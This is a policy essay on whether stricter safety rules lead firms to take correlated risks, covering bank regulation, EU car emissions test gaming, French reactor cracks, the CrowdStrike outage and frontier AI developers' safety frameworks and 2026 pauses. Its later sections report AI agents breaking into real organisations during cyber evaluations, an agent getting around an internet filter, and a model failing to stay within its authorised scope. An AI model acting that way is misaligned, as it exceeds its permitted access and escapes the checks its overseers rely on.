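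In Bräuning and Fillat's 2025 study, American banks moved away from loans that did badly in the stress tests, even among assets with identical capital charges. Low charges therefore can't explain all of the convergence, and the shared stress scenario also had an effect.

These studies do not separately track holdings of government bonds or top-rated securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans), the assets that low capital charges would be most likely to have led many banks to buy. They therefore do not show how much those charges contributed to banks' shared exposures before the financial crisis or during Europe's later debt crisis.

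### Did the whole system become riskier?

*Bank regulation and systemic risk* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared banks in 65 countries from 2001 to 2013. It scored each bank by how much its shares lost on average on the stock market's worst 5% of days, so a higher score means larger losses when the market falls sharply. The average score across 6,305 observations was 0.99, and banks in countries with stricter regulation tended to have higher scores.

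The association is modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the overall strictness of regulation went with a rise of about 0.07, or 7.5% of the average. The overall index combines four kinds of rule, and none of them measures how much capital a bank must hold:

- limits on a bank's activities in securities, insurance and real estate
- rules on what may count as a bank's initial capital
- powers that force supervisors to act when a bank weakens
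- the powers of the deposit insurer, which had no significant association with the risk score.

One explanation Chen and colleagues offer for their result is that limits on activities could make banks more alike by confining them to the same business. Another is that strict rules make it harder to raise capital in a crisis. They did not measure how similar the banks' portfolios were, so the result doesn't show that banks becoming more alike was the cause.

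Governments might also regulate more strictly because their banks are already risky. To address this, Chen and colleagues used the fact that countries adopted Basel II in different years. Adoption raised a bank's risk score by 0.175 on average, and they found no significant trend beforehand. The estimated increase grew from 0.28 in the first year after adoption to 1.00 in the sixth. But the data end in 2013, so only countries that had adopted Basel II by 2007 could have a sixth year, and those countries went through the financial crisis under the new rules. The method removes shocks that affected all countries equally, but if the crisis hit the early adopters harder, the estimated increase could reflect the crisis rather than Basel II.

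Chen and colleagues also used a country's distance from the equator to predict how strict its rules would be, and again found more risk under stricter regulation. This method works only if latitude affects bank shares through regulation alone, which is doubtful because latitude is also related to wealth and institutional quality. Their finding is a reason to look closely at how rules are designed, but it is not good evidence that raising capital requirements increases systemic risk.

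The association between strict rules and systemic risk was weaker for banks with more equity. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Laeven and others that found much lower systemic risk at well-capitalised banks. For AI developers, the comparable distinction is between resources that help a firm absorb a failure and rules that leave it fewer ways to operate.

Evidence on crises is mixed. Haufler and Lülfesmann cite research that linked higher capital requirements to more stable banks and to better performance during the financial crisis. But they report that Jordà and colleagues (2021), using long-run data from 17 countries, found no evidence that higher capital ratios made banking crises less likely. That study examined the capital banks had, not the capital regulators required. Banks may hold more capital when they or their lenders expect trouble, which would hide some of its protective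 effect.

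## Cases from cars, nuclear power and security software

The bank studies show firms becoming more alike or less alike, but none recorded firms failing together. In three cases from other industries, many products or plants did fail at once. European cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests, cracked pipes shut down a group of French nuclear reactors, and a faulty update crashed millions of computers running CrowdStrike's security software. Researchers have measured the car emissions in detail. The reactor and software cases carry less weight because they rest on widely reported facts, not on studies that isolate the effect of a rule.

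### Fuel economy and a predictable test

Before 2007, no European law limited cars' fuel consumption. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each carmaker's new cars, which in effect limits their fuel consumption, and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. According to Reynaert and Sallee (2019), *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, no carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and firms that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several governments also tied car taxes to the same official emissions figures.

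That figure came from a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed sequence of speeds. Carmakers paid the test facilities and had a lot of freedom in preparing the cars. Media and industry accounts describe carmakers removing mirrors and optional equipment, taping over seams and over-inflating tyres. They could also tune an engine to do well at the exact speeds in the test.

Reynaert and Sallee compared official fuel consumption figures with 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. The oldest models used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test, and models released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. About 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began did not occur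 on the road.

The gap grew at every carmaker in the study, and the largest gaps were at Renault, Toyota and Ford. It also grew by similar amounts across models, which suggests that carmakers were gaming the test for their whole ranges.

The timing is good evidence that the rule contributed. Carmakers had used the same test for consumer labels for about a decade before the rule, and the gap was much smaller then. After 2007, a good result became worth more. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a binding rule roughly triples what a single carmaker gains by gaming the test while its rivals stay honest. The gap still grew by 34 to 41 percentage points when they allowed for changes such as driving conditions, the mix of models and the age of the cars.

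However, they had no unaffected carmakers for comparison. The EU announced the rule years ahead, applied it to all carmakers and adjusted each target for vehicle weight so that the burden was similar. The gap was also growing before the rule. Estimates in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), which draw on fuel records that drivers posted on a German website, imply that it rose from 7% in 2001 to 12% in 2006 and 40% in 2016. It

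grew by about one percentage point a year before the announcement and nearly three a year afterwards.

The rule did not make cars burn more fuel, but carmakers cut emissions much less than they reported. Between 2001 and 2016, official emissions per kilometre fell by 31%, while emissions on the road fell by 9%.

The harm from CO2 also adds up, so two carmakers' excess emissions do about twice as much damage as one's (K = 2 in the two-developer example). The case is therefore evidence that firms respond to a rule in similar ways, but it provides little evidence about the extra harm that can arise when failures coincide.

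### Diesel cars and a joint breach

The EU used the same laboratory test for its limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of poisonous gases. For new diesel cars, the limit fell in steps from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2001 to 80 in 2015. After the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, British, French and German authorities drove cars on the road at the speeds set for the laboratory test. Degraeuwe and Weiss (2017) combined these results in *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOx emissions of diesel cars in Europe?*

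| Diesel standard | Cars tested | Legal limit (mg/km) | Average on the road (mg/km) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 56 | 180 | 809 | 4.5 |
| Euro 6, before road testing | 78 | 80 | 377 | 4.7 |

Nearly all of these cars passed the official laboratory test, but only 16% of the Euro 6 cars stayed under the limit on the road. The ICCT, an organisation that studies transport emissions, compiled data on 541 cars and found similar averages of 4.1 and 4.5 times the limits.

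Degraeuwe and Weiss concluded that diesel cars must have been turning their emission controls down or off outside the laboratory. Many policymakers and scientists blamed the gap between laboratory and road emissions on a test that was too gentle to represent real driving. To check this, Degraeuwe and Weiss picked out moments of ordinary driving that matched the test in speed, acceleration, CO2 output and temperature. NOx emissions in those moments were still 206% above the laboratory result, compared with 266% for all road driving. Volkswagen had already admitted fitting 11 million cars with software that recognised a laboratory test.

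Even so, the stricter limit seems to have helped. Between the two standards in the table, the limit fell by 56% and average emissions on the road fell by 53%, so carmakers broke the new limit by about the same multiple as the old one.

Earlier limits were less effective. For a long time, new generations of diesel cars emitted more NOx on the road even as the limits tightened, according to TU Dresden (2025). Among the car cases, this is the closest to a safety rule coinciding with greater harm, but the trend alone doesn't show that the limits caused the increase.

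Some of the cheating was coordinated. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to restrict a technology that neutralises NOx by spraying a fluid into the exhaust. They had agreed to limit the size of the fluid tanks. Larger tanks cost more and take up luggage space, and the firms did not want drivers to have to refill the tanks between annual services.

Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimated that the tanks on European diesel cars held 16 litres on average, 13 litres too few to meet the 2014 standard on the road. They also worked out what the agreement implies about the penalties the three firms expected.

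For example, suppose a carmaker earns 100 if every firm complies. Before penalties, it earns 110 if it cheats alone, because its cars are cheaper and roomier than its rivals', but only 104 if all the firms cheat, because it then has no such advantage. If it prefers complying to cheating alone, it must expect a penalty of at least 10 for cheating alone. If it still agrees to cheat with the others, it must expect a penalty of at most 4 for doing so. A carmaker that makes both choices must therefore expect the penalty to be at least 6 lower when the firms cheat together.

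With this reasoning and a model of the European car market, Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimated that acting together lowered the three firms' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million. A regulator might hesitate to punish a whole industry, especially when national governments enforce EU limits on their own carmakers. But the estimate also includes other effects. A brand suffers less when its rivals share the blame, and a rival that also cheats has less reason to report anyone.

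This is stronger evidence of *joint leniency* than the bank studies offered, because it concerns what firms expected before they broke the rule. But those expectations are inferred from the firms' behaviour, and they cover more than leniency by the regulator. The firms were largely right about governments. By February 2019, no EU member state had fined a carmaker for breaching the rules on approving new models, according to the European Court of Auditors, although some had imposed fines under consumer law and other rules. In the United States, however, Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion.

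The stricter limit gave the three firms something to collude about, because meeting it required larger tanks. The effect of their agreement is uncertain. In one of Alé-Chilet and colleagues' scenarios, the whole industry would have complied without it. In another, the industry would have broken the limit anyway, and the agreement only let the three firms shrink their tanks further. The Commission found only that the firms had agreed not to do better than the law required, and did not rule on whether their cars met the emission limits.

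### What road testing changed

The EU then added a test on public roads, using portable equipment attached to the car. From September 2019 every new diesel car had to emit no more than 168 mg/km in this test, and the limit fell to about 114 mg/km in 2021. By November 2018, 463 diesel types on sale in Germany had already passed. *Exhaust Emissions of In-Use Euro 6d-TEMP and Euro 6d Vehicles* (Valverde Morales, 2022) reported that cars approved under the new system complied both in the laboratory and on the road when the Commission's research centre measured them between 2018 and 2021.

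The EU fixed most of the problem by adding road tests, while keeping the laboratory limit at 80 mg/km. Road testing made the rules stricter, and it also led carmakers to offset less because it left fewer conditions in which a car could pollute freely.

The road test still excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* found that diesel cars approved with a road test had median NOx emissions of 34 mg/km on a city route but 318 mg/km when driven hard. Older diesel cars reached 617 mg/km when driven hard, so the newer ones were cleaner even outside the test's limits, though the comparison covers only seven older cars and three newer ones. GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* reports that, in roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow in 2021, most diesel cars built after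 road testing began still emitted too much, despite significant improvements.

For CO2, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and later required new cars to carry fuel monitors. The monitors show that cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18% more than their official figures in 2021 and 19% more in 2023, according to Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*

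The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on fuel or a charged battery. Their average emissions were about 3.7 times the official figure in 2021 and 5 times in 2023, mainly because the official calculation assumes that drivers use the battery far more than they do. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (The Next Web, 2026) reports an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment, which found that the multiple reached six for cars registered in 2024. A carmaker can therefore lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, much as a bank can raise its capital ratio by favouring assets with low risk weights. The EU plans to correct the calculation in 2027, but carmakers want it to drop the change.

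Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions of all new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15%. Nearly all of the on-road reduction came from the growing number of electric cars. Among cars that burn fuel, on-road emissions fell by only 1%.

### French reactors built to a few designs

France's nuclear reactors are uniform because of an industrial strategy. From the 1970s, the state utility EDF built them in large series, each series with a standard design, and by 2021 it was operating 56 reactors. Safety rules require a thorough inspection of each reactor every ten years. In late 2021, one of these inspections found cracks at Civaux 1, in pipes connected to the system that would inject cooling water in an accident. The cause was *stress corrosion*, in which metal under tension cracks because of its chemical surroundings.

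EDF stopped the three other reactors of the same design, then found similar cracks at Penly 1, which belongs to another series. By the spring of 2022, it had 12 reactors out of service for crack checks or repairs. France's nuclear output fell 23%, from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022. Strikes and maintenance delayed by the pandemic also reduced output, so the cracks account for only part of the loss.

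None of the pipes caused an accident, but EDF stopped the reactors as a precaution, so they stopped supplying electricity at the same time. The layout of the pipes was an important cause of the cracking, and it differed between reactor series. The 32 smaller reactors, which make up most of the fleet, were much less affected, so having more than one design limited the damage.

Standardisation also helped EDF respond. After finding the cracks at Civaux 1, engineers knew where to look in other reactors, and they could reuse a repair once they had developed it. In normal years, a standard design lets builders learn from repetition and lets plants share spare parts, training and operating experience.

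If a standard design caused a loss as large as the whole fall in 2022 once every 40 years, these benefits would need to outweigh an average loss of roughly 0.6% of output a year. That average looks small beside the possible savings, but it understates the cost of losing so much electricity at once. In 2022 France had to import replacement power during a European energy crisis, when it was unusually expensive.

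EDF, France's only nuclear operator, chose standard reactor designs, and there is little sign that a stricter rule made the reactors alike. Strict inspection exposed the defect they shared. The safety response did cause reactors to be shut down at the same time, but the alternative was to leave many running with cracks in the same safety system.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers who used its Falcon software on Windows. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks, and the update made computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart without manual repair. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much greater than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers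 included many airlines, hospitals and banks.

Rules do encourage organisations to buy this type of product. The payment-card industry's security standard requires protection against malicious software, and a 2021 US executive order told federal civilian agencies to adopt tools that detect and respond to attacks on individual computers. But these rules specify what the software must do and leave the choice of supplier open, so they can help explain why an organisation had such software but not why it chose CrowdStrike's.

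Showing that compliance duties drove firms to the same product would require comparing CrowdStrike's market share among firms with such a duty and similar firms without one, before and after the duty began. Without that comparison, the claim is unsupported, because buyers might equally have chosen CrowdStrike for its quality, its reputation or its ability to learn from attacks on other customers.

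A rule could still have increased the number of machines that failed without changing anyone's choice of supplier. Suppose 30% of firms buy security software and a fifth of them choose the same supplier, so that one bad update can stop 6% of all firms. If a new rule raises the share of firms that buy the software to 60% and a fifth of them still use that supplier, the update can stop 12%. The rule might be worthwhile anyway, since it protects twice as many firms from attack.

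It also mattered that CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, it could have caught the fault before most customers received the update. A rule on shared compliance suppliers, including outside testers that several AI developers might use, could therefore limit how quickly one mistake spreads without requiring more suppliers.

### How far the cases support each route

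| Case | Closest route | What happened together | Link to stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Offsetting around one test | Savings on the road fell short at every carmaker studied | Strong on timing, but no unaffected comparison group |
| Diesel NOx | Offsetting, with joint leniency | Cars from many makers exceeded the limit on the road | Stricter limits raised the cost of complying, and a better test reduced the excess |
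| French reactors | Shared design | 12 of 56 reactors were out of service | Weak, since the operator chose the designs |
| CrowdStrike | Shared supplier | 8.5 million devices crashed | Rules may have raised demand, but their effect on the choice of supplier is unproven |

The car cases are only a loose example of *offsetting*. Cars mostly kept emitting the pollution that the test missed, whereas full offsetting would have meant emitting more than before the rule. The closest match is the cars that switched off their emission controls outside the test. A regulator of AI developers would face a similar problem if a model behaved differently during testing.

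These cases became well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often stricter rules lead to such failures. They could be three cases out of ten or out of ten thousand. Estimating the rate would require a list of tightened rules, chosen without regard to what happened next, and some measure of the failures that the stricter rules prevented, which attract no publicity.

A study of famous failures can miss cases like petrol cars. The EU tightened their NOx limit too, from 150 mg/km in 2001 to 60 from Euro 5 onwards, and used the same predictable test. Yet the three petrol cars that Degraeuwe and Weiss examined stayed below the limit on the road.

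## How AI developers have responded to requirements so far

Frontier AI developers adopted their own safety rules before governments imposed any. Their published frameworks describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developers intend to have in place before releasing a model with those capabilities. Legal requirements are so new that most of the evidence concerns how developers treat their own rules.

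### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. In that case, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

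GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The wording differs a good deal among, for example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

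| Framework | How rivals matter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The four conditions above |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | If similar public models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk; its security may match that of similar models | None specific to rivals |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It promises to delay its most capable models only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are well protected | It stays free to pause in other cases |
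| Meta, version 2 | It compares its model with outside ones to anticipate risks and choose safeguards | Senior managers review the remaining risk |

OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. An internal committee considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions don't apply to that step.

Clauses like these can cause one developer's weakening of its safeguards to spread to others. Suppose developers A, B and C each score 8 out of 10 for the strength of their safeguards, and A drops to 3. B has a clause like OpenAI's, so it can drop to 4 and still be more protective than A. C may match the security of similar models, so it can drop to 3. If both do, A's decision has weakened safeguards at all three developers, even though neither B nor C would have moved first and neither ends up below A. The condition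 about overall risk might stop B, but B itself judges whether it meets that condition.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of risk. Someone who wants help with an attack needs only one poorly guarded model, so a second may add little risk once A's is available. But the risk of an accident inside the companies grows with each developer that weakens its safeguards, because any of them could lose control of a model.

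Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Under it, the company considers rivals' weak safeguards when judging whether people could misuse a model, but not when judging the deployment safeguards for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers every risk category the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

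Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its protection is at least as good as theirs.

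That leaves out the situation most like a race, in which Anthropic has close rivals and at least one of them is careless. The policy does not promise to delay in that case, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause. The second promise could make caution spread, since Anthropic would have to improve its safeguards if every rival adopted better ones. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the same firms can settle into either restraint or racing depending on what they expect of each other.

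Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. But the policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was preparing for a rival's carelessness rather than reacting to it. One of the people responsible for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

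A second reason for the rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The old policy was in effect a safety requirement that became stricter as models improved, which gave the company a reason to be lenient in judging whether a model had crossed a threshold.

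On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the threats the standard addressed did not warrant protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the timing is also consistent with easing a requirement just before it became binding.

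### Whether anyone has used the clauses

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a rival's weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's clause would require it to announce such a decision, but Google DeepMind's wording would allow a competitor's poor safeguards to influence a decision without an announcement. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates the model "high risk" before safeguards and justifies its release by citing Meta's own measures to reduce that risk.

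Meta has also changed the wording of its policy. The earlier version, *Frontier AI Framework*, said that Meta would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in version 2 mentions only a table of measures. This is weak evidence that Meta's behaviour has changed, and nothing links the new wording to a particular competitor.

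Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Military customers offered all four companies the same reward at the same time, which could explain this parallel loosening even if new safety rules played no part.

None of these changes has a comparison group. All the large developers consider competitors' models in some way, and no similar company operated under different rules over the same period. The clauses show that developers have prepared to lower their safety standards if competitors do, but not that a stricter law led them to write the clauses.

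### What the laws have changed in the frameworks

The laws have had a more visible effect on developers' paperwork, mostly by expanding the risks it covers. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's law and the EU's code of practice. It covers incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's voluntary framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

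The legal document also brings back a risk that OpenAI had dropped. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. The EU code, published that July, requires developers to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and the legal document covers all four. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and lists no risk levels for it.

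Google DeepMind's framework now also covers harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign the code, and its framework covers only chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta is the closest thing to a comparison group among these frameworks, but it is only one company and differs from the others in many other ways.

Anthropic has also moved some legal duties into documents separate from its voluntary promises. This lets a developer loosen its voluntary promises without changing the ones it makes to regulators. A law could therefore secure a common minimum while developers weaken the promises that go beyond it, although there is no evidence that Anthropic separated the documents for this purpose.

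The EU code also lets a developer do less safety work on a model, for example by skipping independent external evaluation, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the full process. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives this provision its own heading in an example framework drawn mainly from the code.

The reference model can belong to another company, but only if the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. In practice, this mostly limits developers to their own earlier models and to open models that anyone can download and examine. Unlike the companies' own clauses, this provision doesn't let a developer do less because a rival is careless. But if the tests missed a flaw in the reference model, developers could release similar models with the same flaw after less testing.

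### The pauses of 2026

Developers also moved in parallel towards less risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on some of the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

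Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned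 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On these accounts, incidents and test results came first. The two companies' summer pauses overlapped, but each had its own incident to respond to, so the overlap does not show that one followed the other.

OpenAI's own rules also seem to have slowed some of its work, but only for a few weeks. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach that level, and it paused the internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but restricted the full cyber capabilities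 to a small group of testers.

Peer pressure is clearer in what the companies promised. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call for pacing and pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

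Altman's pledge is the best example of one developer's caution prompting another's, because he tied it to a rival's pledge. But a developer can give evaluators access without slowing down, and neither company promised to keep to a slower pace on its own. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These responses fit Gan's model, in which one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common limit.

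None of these accounts gives a legal order as the reason for a pause. The law may still have influenced these decisions, since the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. Separating the law's influence from that of the incidents would require a similar developer that had an incident but faced no regulator, or faced the same regulators but had no incident. No such comparison is available, and developers may also have paused work without saying so.

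### Compute thresholds and release dates

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers had two more years to comply for models already on the market. This gave them a reason to release new models just before that date. Google made Gemini 2.5 Deep Think available on 1 August, but it had announced the model in May, so the release date is weak evidence that it was trying to get the extra time. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify for the extension.

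A few dates can't settle the question. Developers also had little to gain by hurrying, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. A better test would count releases in the weeks around the date the duties took effect and compare models subject to them with smaller models that were not. No such study appears to exist.

The evidence that developers designed models to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is just as thin. In April 2026, Meta claimed that new methods let it reach the same capabilities as its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", as Fortune (2026) reported. But Maverick itself was probably below the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each active parameter (a number the model has learned and uses in a given step) and each token (a word or part of a word) in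 the training data. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations,

or less than a quarter of the threshold. This leaves out the compute behind a larger model that helped to train it. Meta had an obvious commercial reason to want a tenfold saving, and it intended to train larger models with the new methods.

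Developers have moved towards methods that the EU's training-compute threshold captures poorly. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a version of an existing model that coordinates several agents while it works on an answer. The threshold counts the compute used in training, including reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses to answer. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, without bringing it closer to the threshold.

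Hacker and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and greater efficiency were undermining the threshold before the EU had properly implemented it. This is a good reason to doubt the threshold as a measure of risk, but it doesn't show that the threshold caused developers to shift to these methods, because the methods also cut costs and improved results on difficult problems.

Many developers have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. If developers were limiting training compute to stay under the threshold, an unusual number of models should fall just below it. Economists look for such bunching around tax thresholds, but it would be hard to detect here because the largest developers no longer publish their training compute. Researchers also lack a natural comparison group, since the threshold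 applies to every developer that sells in the EU.

### Chip controls and Chinese developers

US export controls are the closest thing to a binding compute limit on advanced AI developers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The controls are meant to protect national security rather than make Chinese models safer, but they did stop companies from buying the chips they wanted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. The limit was never complete, because companies could still use stockpiled chips and smuggled hardware, buy chips that the rules permitted, and rent computers abroad.

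DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model shows how US export controls could affect design. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for China by slowing the connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and the United States banned its sale there too in 2023. DeepSeek adapted to the slower connections by limiting how many machines exchanged data about each token.

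V3 also uses a *mixture of experts*, which saves compute by dividing a model into many parts and activating only a few of them for each token. Published descriptions of open models show that other Chinese developers chose the same design, and so did American developers that could buy any chip they wanted.

| Model | Developer's country | Parameters in total | Active per token | Method of saving memory on long texts |
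|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | China | 671 billion | 37 billion | Compresses what it stores |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | China | 235 billion | 22 billion | Shares stored data within groups |
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | China | 456 billion | 46 billion | Stores a running summary in most layers |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | China | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Compresses what it stores |
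| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | United States | 400 billion | 17 billion | Shares stored data within groups |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | United States | 117 billion | 5 billion | Shares stored data within groups |

All six models activate between about 3% and 10% of their parameters at a time, so a chip shortage can't be the only reason for this design. The Chinese developers used three different ways of saving memory, so they didn't converge on everything. Moonshot could adopt DeepSeek's method because DeepSeek had published it, and open publication may explain the similarities between Chinese models just as well as the controls do.

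The American models are a partial but poor comparison group because the strongest ones are closed and their developers reveal little about how they work. These models may be at least as similar to one another as the Chinese models are.

Chinese developers may also have converged by learning from the same American models. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which can save a lot of compute and research. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

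These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which suggests that the three companies relied on Claude to different extents. Distillation is attractive even without a chip shortage. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained their Alpaca model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model because this method was cheap. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know how much Chinese developers would have distilled if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

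There is even less evidence that the controls made Chinese developers less careful. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade for safety in 2026, but it also failed xAI in the United States and Mistral in France, neither of which faced the same limit on chips.

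## Shared testers and similar models

Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for several frontier developers. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of Irregular's tests had an internet connection they should not have had. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had used it to break into the systems of real organisations. The case shows that frontier developers can share a point of failure. But it supports the claim that stricter rules make developers take the same risks only if the law led the developers to use Irregular, and there is little sign that it did.

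### One contractor, four developers

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers run them with some safeguards switched off to measure what the model itself can do. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left the machines online. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Some models that had trouble reaching the simulated target attacked the real website.

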